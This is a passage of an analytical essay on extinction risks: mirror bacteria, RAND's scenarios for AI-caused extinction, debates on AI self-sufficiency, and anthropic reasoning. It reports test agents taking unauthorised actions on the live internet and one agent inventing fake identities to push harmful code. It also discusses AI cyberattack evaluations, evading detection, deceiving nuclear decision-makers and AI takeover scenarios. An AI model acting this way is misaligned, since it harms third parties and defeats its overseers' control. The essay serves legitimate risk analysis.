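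Cooper and Sweere accept that some immune defences would still work against mirror bacteria, but this does little to reassure them. They compare the danger to two inherited disorders, each of which disables one important part of the immune system. At least 40 per cent of patients with these disorders die despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria might evade more defences than either disorder removes. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Ordinary bacteria can attach to and invade human tissue in ways that would probably not work for mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues respond that bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and that people stay healthy because their immune systems kill them.

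Scientists could settle some of this without building anything dangerous. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, as saying that testing whether the immune system detects mirror molecules "shouldn't be hard" for anyone with a laboratory and money.

### Spread and control

In one experiment, researchers could still detect mirror DNA in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted only a day. This shows that enzymes in nature have trouble breaking down mirror molecules. A living mirror bacterium might not last as long, though, because heat and drying would harm it as much as any other bacterium.

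The rest of the argument about spread is inferred, mostly from what invasive species do when they arrive somewhere without predators. Adamala and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The technical report behind the warning, as quoted by the journalist Micah Hanks, says that losing "keystone species", on which many others depend, could severely disrupt ecosystems.

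Doctors might be able to treat some patients. Cooper and Sweere expect certain existing antibiotics to work because those drugs have no handedness, but Ireland cites computer simulations suggesting that few would. Antibiotics also usually rely on the immune system to clear the remaining bacteria, and every patient might be as vulnerable to mirror bacteria as someone without an immune system.

Nobody could treat a whole forest or ocean for mirror bacteria. Biologists might release mirror viruses that infect the bacteria, but the viruses would run short of hosts and die back before they had infected the last of them. Like people, mirror bacteria would be hard to exterminate because some would always be in places the threat hadn't reached.

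The evidence is therefore good for several parts of the argument but thin for the claim that they would combine to produce a global disaster. Participants at a US workshop in September 2025 complained that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The most direct test would require making a mirror bacterium and observing its effects, but the warning is meant to prevent anyone from making one.

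### The four obstacles

If mirror bacteria behaved as critics fear, one release might overcome the protection that distance, hiding and time give people. Animals, travellers and ocean currents would carry the bacteria everywhere, so the share of people reached, *r*, could come close to 1. Because the bacteria would feed and reproduce on their own, nobody would have to keep factories running or obey further orders. Waiting would also help people less than it does in an epidemic.

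The share killed, *f*, is unknown. If mirror bacteria infected all eight billion people and killed 40 per cent, as the inherited disorders do, 4.8 billion would survive. They could be infected again, and might lose crops and livestock too. If every new round killed 40 per cent of the survivors, it would take 29 rounds to bring the population below 4,000. Later rounds would probably be less deadly, since the survivors would tend to be the people best able to fight the infection. Some might also live in buildings with filtered air, and if the infection spread slowly, there would be time to prepare these buildings. The warning gives serious grounds for fearing a catastrophe worse than any on record, but weaker grounds for fearing that everyone would die.

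That outcome could happen by accident. Cooper and Sweere cite a study of about 70 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human activity exposed people to dangerous pathogens, and most were accidents. Wartime physicists also feared igniting the atmosphere by accident, but they could calculate that the fire would go out. Biologists have no equation for predicting whether mirror bacteria would die out.

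Deliberate use makes much less sense, because the weapon would also harm its makers and everyone they cared about. But in the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues write that someone might pursue mirror life, mistakenly believing it would make a controllable weapon.

### How long the inability may last

For now, the limit holds because nobody can build a mirror bacterium. No one has even built an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make one piece of mirror protein about 470 amino acids long. A bacterium has hundreds or thousands of different components, many of which scientists have not yet described.

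Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that it would take ten to thirty years and cost about half a billion dollars. George Church, who signed the warning, thinks it may be closer, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. AI could shorten these timelines if it speeds up biological research.

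Half a billion dollars is less than 1 per cent of Arnold's lowest estimate of the cost of a cobalt bomb, in today's money. Aum Shinrikyo, which collected hundreds of millions, might almost have afforded it, but the cult could not have hired the large teams of world-class chemists and biologists that the work needs. Such teams are usually easy to notice, because they publish papers, apply for grants and order unusual materials. But the Soviet Union hid a far larger biological programme for years. Later groups could also copy whatever the first one had worked out.

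### What scientists and funders have agreed

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling new evidence shows that they would be safe. Laboratories can make bacteria that depend on an artificial nutrient, but someone could later remove that dependence.

The response has been quick by the standards of science policy:

- Scientists discussed the risks at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Washington in 2025, and a statement from that year's "Spirit of Asilomar" conference took much the same position as the warning.
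- Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, as MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026), in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, report.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium.
- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not pay for work leading to mirror organisms. The British government's research funder went less far, merely adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.
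- In February 2026 a Chinese arms control association and the American Nuclear Threat Initiative jointly called for international safeguards.

None of this binds a laboratory that disagrees. But Think Global Health published a statement by researchers who said they knew of no scientist still working towards mirror bacteria. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) assessed mirror-life research using a method they had developed for risky experiments on viruses. They concluded that mirror molecules were worth pursuing, but that the risks of mirror organisms far outweighed the benefits. Agreement is not complete. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes symposia in Japan at which scientists still discussed the possible benefits of making mirror life.

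The harder dispute is about the research that comes before a living mirror cell. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones, so they could make good medicines, and Adamala and colleagues want that work to continue. Scientists mainly disagree about mirror ribosomes, mirror versions of the structures that make proteins in cells. Adamala would stop before building one, because she thinks the remaining path to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu is trying to build a mirror ribosome, which he expects to speed up the search for drugs, and he sees an enormous gap between a ribosome and an organism.

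Zhu would rather wait until someone assembles the first ordinary living cell from parts. He thinks governments would still have time after that checkpoint to write rules about mirror cells. Kalra and colleagues think that adjusting the rules as science advances would give little protection, because there may be few reliable warnings and it could already be too late to act after the first success. Zhu's checkpoint would be easy to recognise, but a treaty can take a decade to negotiate. Governments could negotiate now and have the strictest rules take effect when someone reaches the checkpoint.

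### Can restraint preserve the limit?

Scientists have restrained themselves before. In the 1970s geneticists paused work on moving genes between organisms until they had safety rules, which they argued over at the Asilomar conference centre in California in 1975. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the meeting was "incredibly messy" and produced guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability. Those geneticists wanted to resume their work under safer conditions, whereas biologists who heed the 2024 warning would give up a goal altogether.

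A norm can also fail because one person ignores it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should do this yet. The law professor Alta Charo told the National Academies workshop that closer contact between regulators and scientific societies might have stopped him. She also noted that UNESCO's proposed moratorium has no means of enforcement.

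The worst precedent is the Soviet Union, which expanded its biological weapons programme while signing a treaty against such weapons, and told its scientists that the Americans were cheating. To avoid that kind of suspicion, Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States work openly with China and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is doing so. The United States would give up little by making this promise, since a country gains nothing by matching a rival's mirror bacteria. President Truman, by contrast, had a strong reason to develop the hydrogen bomb, because he feared that the Soviet Union would get it first. He went ahead even though Fermi and Rabi had warned against it before anyone could build one.

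Restraint has a better chance with mirror bacteria than it had with nuclear weapons because mirror bacteria have no good use. If scientists could eventually learn to build them but choose not to, humanity will still be protected by its inability to make them, but only for as long as people keep making that choice.

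## An AI system as the actor

Scientists who decide not to build mirror bacteria are partly protecting themselves, because an infection could kill them and their families. An AI system has no body to infect, so it could use weapons that human actors have reason to fear. It also wouldn't tire or lose interest. But it runs on machines that people build, power and repair, and those machines would stop if it killed those people.

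In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published the RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

### RAND's three scenarios

Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed, and tried to disprove it. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American, they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They excluded disasters that left enough survivors to rebuild the population. They examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

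They found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Disease was harder to rule out. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. But communities that had isolated themselves would still be left. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

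The heating scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. If an AI sped up ordinary climate change, people could still move to cooler places, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

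Like the dust from a cobalt bomb, the gases would reach everyone through the air and keep having an effect after whoever made them was gone. The plan doesn't require an AI, and RAND admits that it is unclear how one would help. A large state that already had a chemical industry would be better placed to carry it out than an AI that first had to take one over.

Secrecy would be difficult for either of them. Making 300 million tonnes in ten years would mean making 30 million tonnes a year, and if one part in two thousand of that leaked, 15,000 tonnes would escape each year. Atmospheric scientists have detected a smaller leak than that. In 2018 they reported that someone was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year more than expected of CFC-11, a gas that governments had banned because it destroys ozone, and another team later traced much of it to eastern China. But the extra CFC-11 had been escaping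 for about five years before anyone reported it, and in that time a secret producer could make half of its stock. Even after the release, the oceans would take years or decades to warm, so people would have some time to try to cool the planet.

RAND also considered combining methods. A disease might not need to kill more than 99 per cent of people if the attacker then launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. If three disasters each killed 99 per cent of the people still alive, only 8,000 of today's eight billion would be left. But survivors of the first disaster might be the hardest to reach with the second, because they would tend to live in remote places or be good at hiding. They would also be short of food and medicine, though, and RAND thinks that even a viable group of survivors could later die out in a natural disaster.

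From the three scenarios, the team worked out four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. an objective of causing extinction;
2. control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep going without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

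### Can a list of known methods settle the question?

Critics object that RAND studied three methods people already know about and gave no reason why a more capable AI would use only those. A beginner can be confident that a grandmaster will win at chess without being able to predict the moves. A similar study in 2020, for example, would probably have left out mirror bacteria, because hardly anyone then thought they were dangerous.

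The study's logic has the same weakness. A single convincing scenario would disprove RAND's hypothesis, but failing to find one among three doesn't prove it.

A defender of RAND can reply that "it would think of something" is impossible to test, and that critics should describe at least one method that would work. Because RAND asked a narrow question, it could also tell governments what to guard against. Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics, all of which would also help against human attackers.

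Some of RAND's findings also depend very little on how clever the attacker is. They resemble the calculation that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, which rested on physics that no designer could change. RAND's nuclear finding is partly of this kind, since an AI could not make today's warheads burn more fuel than is available. It could build more warheads, but only with huge factories. No similar calculation exists for the worst disease an AI could design, so the critics' objection is much stronger there.

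Another objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. In May 1940 German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might take control first and decide what to do with people later. This is a good reason to worry that people could lose control long before an AI could kill everyone. But the German army had already overrun much of the Netherlands, and it then relied on Dutch officials, police and railway workers to run the country. An AI that ruled people would still depend on them until it had something to replace them.

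RAND may also have underestimated the defenders. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that technology able to produce a terrible weapon would also improve protection against it. He was answering a forecast in which an AI kills people with a disease that spreads unnoticed. He doubts that such a disease could spread worldwide undetected if people were constantly checking for new viruses. His argument is weaker if the weapon arrives before people have installed the defences. Somebody also has to pay for these defences in every country, because an attacker can choose the country with the fewest.

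### An objective

It is easy to give an AI system a terrible objective. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself), and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted on Twitter about one it found, the giant Soviet bomb of 1961. ChaosGPT was harmless because it had none of the other three things on RAND's list.

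An AI could also acquire a dangerous objective that nobody gave it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, draw an analogy with evolution, according to Lawfare. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but people ended up craving ice cream and crisps. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a company could similarly reward an AI for being helpful and honest and end up with one that had quite different aims and saw little use in keeping people around.

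The analogy explains how aims can drift, but it doesn't show that they would drift far enough to make an AI kill everyone. So far, there is better evidence that agents will cause harm in pursuit of ordinary goals. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, discovered that some agents had acted against real people and organisations when they were supposed to be solving a computer security problem. The institute ran the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

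The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had switched off some safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, without explicitly telling them what not to do there. Even so, a person in the same position would probably have understood that real strangers were not part of the exercise. The incident doesn't suggest that these agents wanted anybody dead, but an AI with a harmless goal might do more serious damage if it had more power and ignored limits in the same way.

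### Control of physical systems

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute's earlier test networks had contained a weak route for the models to find, but Zero Energy had none. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months building the network with a security firm.

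| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its test networks before. The institute had reported only in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer.

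But the models had their safeguards off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found that the older of the two models could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The results may differ because the targets were different, so it is still unclear how the newest model would do against a well-defended power station or weapons system.

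A company network is also very different from the machinery RAND had in mind. The nearest evidence comes from Cooling Tower, another of the institute's simulations, which models an industrial control system. A version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Industrial control systems operate pumps, valves and other equipment, so breaking into one could cause physical damage.

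Breaking a factory is easier than running it. An intruder might stop a chemical plant with a few commands, but producing millions of tonnes of gas requires raw materials, repairs and workers who don't notice anything odd. An AI that shut down the power grid could also cut off its own electricity.

RAND identified three ways an AI could bring about a nuclear attack. A government could deliberately give the AI a part in the decision to launch. The AI could deceive the people who make that decision, with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data, like the false warning that Petrov received. Or it could gain control of the weapons through a computer network if safeguards had become weak. The first two ways don't require breaking into the weapons systems. All three could cause a terrible war, but RAND's finding that some people would survive applies no matter who starts the war.

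### Persuading people and staying hidden

In the most serious case from August, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. According to Mobile Europe, it researched the people who ran the project, invented online identities and used them to try to persuade one of those people to approve the code. A human reviewer spotted the problem and refused to approve it.

An agent that is refused can easily try someone else. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one helper among 300 people. But persuasion makes hiding harder, because anyone who refuses may tell others. If each person also had a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm that investigators took seriously, the agent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of staying hidden after approaching all 300. It would do better to offer people ordinary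 paid work without telling them what it was for, as the Manhattan Project did.

AI systems seem to be improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent. In its tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, Astra succeeded 100 per cent of the time and Sol 85 per cent. The Zero Energy test had no defenders watching, so it could not show whether the models would have escaped notice.

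The AI Security Institute contained the August incident within about an hour of discovering it. This was a good response, but the agents had already been active for some time. An AI that wanted to kill everyone might have to stay hidden for years.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems unable to cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The December test is evidence of rapid progress on access, but it provides much less evidence about the other four.

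### The people who keep AI running

In 2022 Yudkowsky described a scenario in which an AI makes everyone on earth suddenly fall over dead. The research group AI Impacts replied that in a society like today's, the AI would also doom itself, because people run the power stations it needs. An AI that understood this would have the same reason to spare people that Genghis Khan had for sparing his captives. An AI that did not care about its own survival might attack anyway, but it would probably shut down before it had found everyone.

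Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a way to tell when this protection will end. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting chips, power stations, factories and robots that could keep making copies of itself if all humans suddenly died.

Electricity would probably fail first. Coal and gas plants need regular fuel deliveries, and somebody has to repair power lines after storms. Solar panels with batteries could run for longer, but wear, dirt and damage would gradually reduce their output.

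Data centres also need regular repairs. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained one of its models on 16,384 chips and that unexpected faults had interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software dealt with nearly all of these interruptions without much human help, but it can't replace a burnt-out chip. An AI could carry on with the chips it had left. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, about 35 per cent of the original number would still work after ten years.

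To replace its chips, an AI system would need some of the most complicated factories in the world. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Aum's scientists lacked the same kind of tacit knowledge. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on these workers' skills, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn by reading and experimenting.

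Chips also need very pure quartz and materials from mines all over the world. Lee says that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, somebody has to be there. He gives similar examples of people who climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Because these jobs are spread out, a small group of people living in one place could not do them all.

Cotra guesses that it currently takes tens of millions of people to keep AI systems running. If it takes 20 million, an AI could kill 99.75 per cent of humanity and still have enough workers, provided it spared the right ones and they cooperated. Its dependence on people therefore protects the species much better than any particular person. Cotra also worries about the number falling, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might find enough who would help willingly or could be forced to.

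An AI might also be able to cause extinction without being fully self-sufficient. If its only goal were to kill everyone, it would not have to build new chip factories as long as its existing machines outlasted the last survivors. It would still need electricity and working robots until it had found those survivors, and robots moving through forests and mountains would probably break down much sooner than chips in a building.

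### When could machines take over this work?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years of January 2026, and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots lack good enough brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee is more worried about their bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and human bodies repair themselves and can work for decades. A robot that has to return to the factory every week to have a worn-out motor replaced will not replace many workers.

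Even a robot that usually succeeded might need people around it. Suppose one packed car parts correctly 96 per cent of the time. It would fail 40 times in every thousand attempts, which might be acceptable if someone was nearby to deal with the mistakes. With nobody there, some of those failures might stop the line. Lee expects that in many jobs machines will do 95 to 99 per cent of the work and people will do the rest.

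An AI system would also need enough robots. Cotra thinks ten million might be enough, but Lee has in mind 100 million or a billion. Cotra says companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they started at 10,000 a year and doubled their output annually, they would have made ten million after about ten years and 100 million after about fourteen, assuming none broke. Cotra and Lee agree that an increase in the number of reliable humanoid robots would be evidence for the shorter forecast.

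In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the process into three stages. At "adequacy", machines can produce at least something in an industry without people. At "parity", removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because they would be getting in the way. Farming hasn't reached even the first stage. Tractors have made farmers much more productive, but there would be no harvest without people to drive and repair them.

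Cotra thinks AI is close to adequacy in AI research. If people stopped doing this research today, she expects AI agents would get stuck and progress would halt within weeks, but she wouldn't be very surprised to be wrong. She expects supremacy in research in about five years or sooner, after which AI would spread rapidly into mining, power and chip-making.

She also sees a route that needs few ordinary robots. A very capable AI might direct laboratory research until it had designed tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. Lee thinks that enough clever AI systems would probably work something out eventually, but that it might take decades. This disagreement is harder to settle than the one about robots, because nobody can say when a technology that doesn't exist yet will arrive.

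### The case for slow change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. They take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, but they see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and long, messy tasks with no clear measure of success. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that compared AI to electricity and the internet.

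Lee's experience with delivery robots supports this view. Six years ago he visited a university where simple wheeled robots were bringing people lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind the robots has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't everywhere, even though he can't think of any major technical breakthrough they needed.

Cotra thinks the AI industry will move faster than that. In Planned Obsolescence she points out that it is less regulated than consumer-facing businesses, and that its leading companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical shortages would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. She may be right about software companies, but they also depend on mines and electricity suppliers, which don't usually change so quickly.

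Slow adoption would help protect against extinction by keeping people necessary for longer. It would do much less to prevent a cyberattack, because an attacker doesn't wait for an organisation to adopt new technology. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want societies to become better at withstanding harm instead of relying only on making the models safe.

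### Extinction that nobody intends

RAND concluded that none of its three scenarios would plausibly kill everyone unless someone was trying to. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, disagree that such intent is always necessary. They define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all human beings, and classify possible cases by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They illustrate each category with a story, offered as a possibility to avoid and not as a prediction.

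| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy and farmland, and people starve |
| States | Automated defences react to each other until a border conflict becomes a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a disease after vaccinating its staff |
| Individuals | Small groups practise in simulated worlds, then attack people everywhere |
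| An AI system | AI systems win a war with human allies, replace human workers, then kill the survivors |

A case counts as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people. In the story about states, for example, each government wants to defend its territory, but its drones keep fighting as its people die. In the story about an AI system, the machines build an economy that can run without people before they kill the last humans, as one would expect from Cotra's argument.

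In the story where nobody intends to kill, people first buy robots to help with chores and office work. Some robots gain legal rights and become workers and customers, and companies increasingly make things for other machines. Solar panels then earn more than crops, so landowners cover their fields with panels. People protest, but by then they have little money or political power, and most die of hunger or pollution.

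An AI in this story doesn't need the objective of causing extinction, which is RAND's first requirement, and it has nothing to hide. Ordinary business gives machines control of factories and land, and eventually removes their need for human help. People have driven many species to extinction in much the same way, by clearing land for farms and houses without wanting the animals dead. Moon, one of the three RAND researchers, has since helped to write a paper that takes up the comparison with nature. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of danger from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

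The story's timetable already looks too fast, since it has humanoid robots becoming commonplace from 2027. More seriously, people would see food becoming scarcer for years while they still had votes, property and armies. They would starve only if they first gave up nearly all of these. The story also ends with most people dead, but a few thousand who kept some farmland could still save the species.

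There is no enemy in this scenario, though people are used to looking for one. It could happen even if no person, state or machine ever became able to kill everyone, because each decision leading to it would harm only a few people.

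## What survival proves, and what happens when more actors gain the means

People have had hydrogen bombs since 1952, and nobody has yet killed everyone. How reassuring this is depends on the length of the record. If the chance of extinction had been 4 per cent in every year since 1952, humanity would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of reaching 2026, so a risk that high is hard to believe. But, as with nuclear war, a risk of 1 per cent a year would have left about an even chance of getting this far. We therefore can't use the record to rule out a risk of that size, at which humanity would probably die out within a century.

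The record of human survival is much better evidence about natural dangers. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old. If natural dangers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the odds of surviving this long would be less than one in a trillion. The record is almost worthless as evidence about capable AI agents, which have existed for only a few years.

Nor can anyone tell from survival alone what people owe it to. Inability, unwillingness and luck would all have produced the same history.

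### Do survivors see a distorted record?

Some philosophers think even a long record of survival is misleading, because nobody is alive to study the worlds that ended. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this selection effect makes people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would leave no observers. The title refers to the histories that nobody could have lived to see.

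Max Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2005. If intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, any intelligent beings will find that their planet has gone billions of years without a fatal disaster. This would be true even if disasters sterilised a typical planet every thousand years, because intelligent life would appear only on the rare planets that escaped them for long enough.

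Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence. In a well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces fifty marksmen, hears them all fire and finds himself alive. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to think they missed on purpose.

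Thomas accepts that the bias is real but argues that a second effect cancels it. If a kind of event has a 10 per cent chance of ending all life each time it happens, and the true average is ten events per planet, the planets that survive will have an average of nine in their records. Geologists who found nine such events in the earth's past might therefore think they should raise their estimate to ten. But planets with fewer events are also more likely to survive, and allowing for that brings the estimate back to nine.

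The chance of having nine events and surviving them all is the chance of having nine events multiplied by 0.9<sup>9</sup>. The second factor is the same whatever the true rate of events is, so surviving the nine events is not evidence for one rate over another. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post, makes the same point with a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. If the inhabitants already know the history of those catastrophes, the colour tells them nothing more about the risk.

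The disagreement is partly about what the evidence is. In a big enough universe, some planet will almost certainly survive by luck, so the existence of observers somewhere proves very little. But people also know that this particular planet survived, which is more likely if the risk is low. Thomas's reply seems right about that second fact.

The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it may appear to. *A Pin and a Balloon* lists nuclear war among the dangers that the selection effect may have hidden, but a full-scale war would probably leave about a billion people alive after two years, and they would know it had happened. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore fairly ordinary evidence, though there isn't much of it.

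A long record of survival is also a poor guide to dangers that somebody has to look for. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a form of ice called ice-nine freezes all the water it touches. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) argues that our survival doesn't rule out such a substance, because water molecules can form so many arrangements that only a tiny fraction have occurred in nature, even over billions of years. Someone who understood water would not search at random. Mirror bacteria are a possible example of such a danger, since biologists might be able to make them even though evolution could not have.

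### Near misses and smaller disasters

Near misses are better evidence than survival because people can live through them and count them in a dangerous world as well as a safe one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been twenty serious false alarms since 1952, each with a 1 in 50 chance of starting a nuclear war. The risk of war from false alarms would have averaged about half a per cent a year. The 1 in 50 is a guess, but historians can debate it by looking at who was on duty and what they believed.

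Smaller disasters can also expose mistakes that might be fatal elsewhere. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would add to the explosion. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

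Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the scientists got this calculation wrong and not the earlier one about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The physics of ignition was different, and the margin was large. Still, if one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, a result of "one in a billion" is much less reassuring than it sounds.

Failures also show which obstacle worked, while a record of only survival or extinction does not. Aum Shinrikyo lacked skill, recruits betrayed the founders of R.I.S.E., and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk did not spread from person to person.

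Near misses have two weaknesses as evidence. Governments hide them, as Soviet officials hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for years. Near misses are also ambiguous, because twenty false alarms that officers caught in time might mean that the system nearly failed twenty times or that it worked twenty times. Disasters that kill 3 per cent of humanity are no better a guide to ones that would kill everybody, since the last few thousand people are much harder to reach than the first few million.

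### Multiplying actors by motives

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), the physician John Sotos proposed a simple model of future risk. Few people have ever had the power to end technical civilisation, but biotechnology might give it to thousands or millions. In the model, *n* is the number of actors with the means, and *p* is each actor's chance of using them in a given year. If the actors decide independently, the chance that at least one acts that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When this chance is small, it is very close to *n* × *p*.

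Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If each of their leaders had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation in any year, the yearly risk would be about 0.09 per cent. If 30,000 people were able to end civilisation, and each had a 1 in a million chance of doing so in any year, the yearly risk would be about 3 per cent. The risk would be about 33 times as high, even though each person would be a hundred times less likely to act than each leader.

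| Actors with the means | Chance that each acts in a year | Risk per year | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.03 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 30,000 | 1 in a million | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 95 per cent | practically none |

With 30,000 actors at 1 in a million, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 23 years. With the nine leaders, it would have an even chance of lasting about 770. Sotos used the PubMed database of medical research to estimate how many people might have the relevant skills, and got a median survival time of decades to centuries even with optimistic assumptions about motives. He suggested this might explain why astronomers haven't heard from other civilisations.

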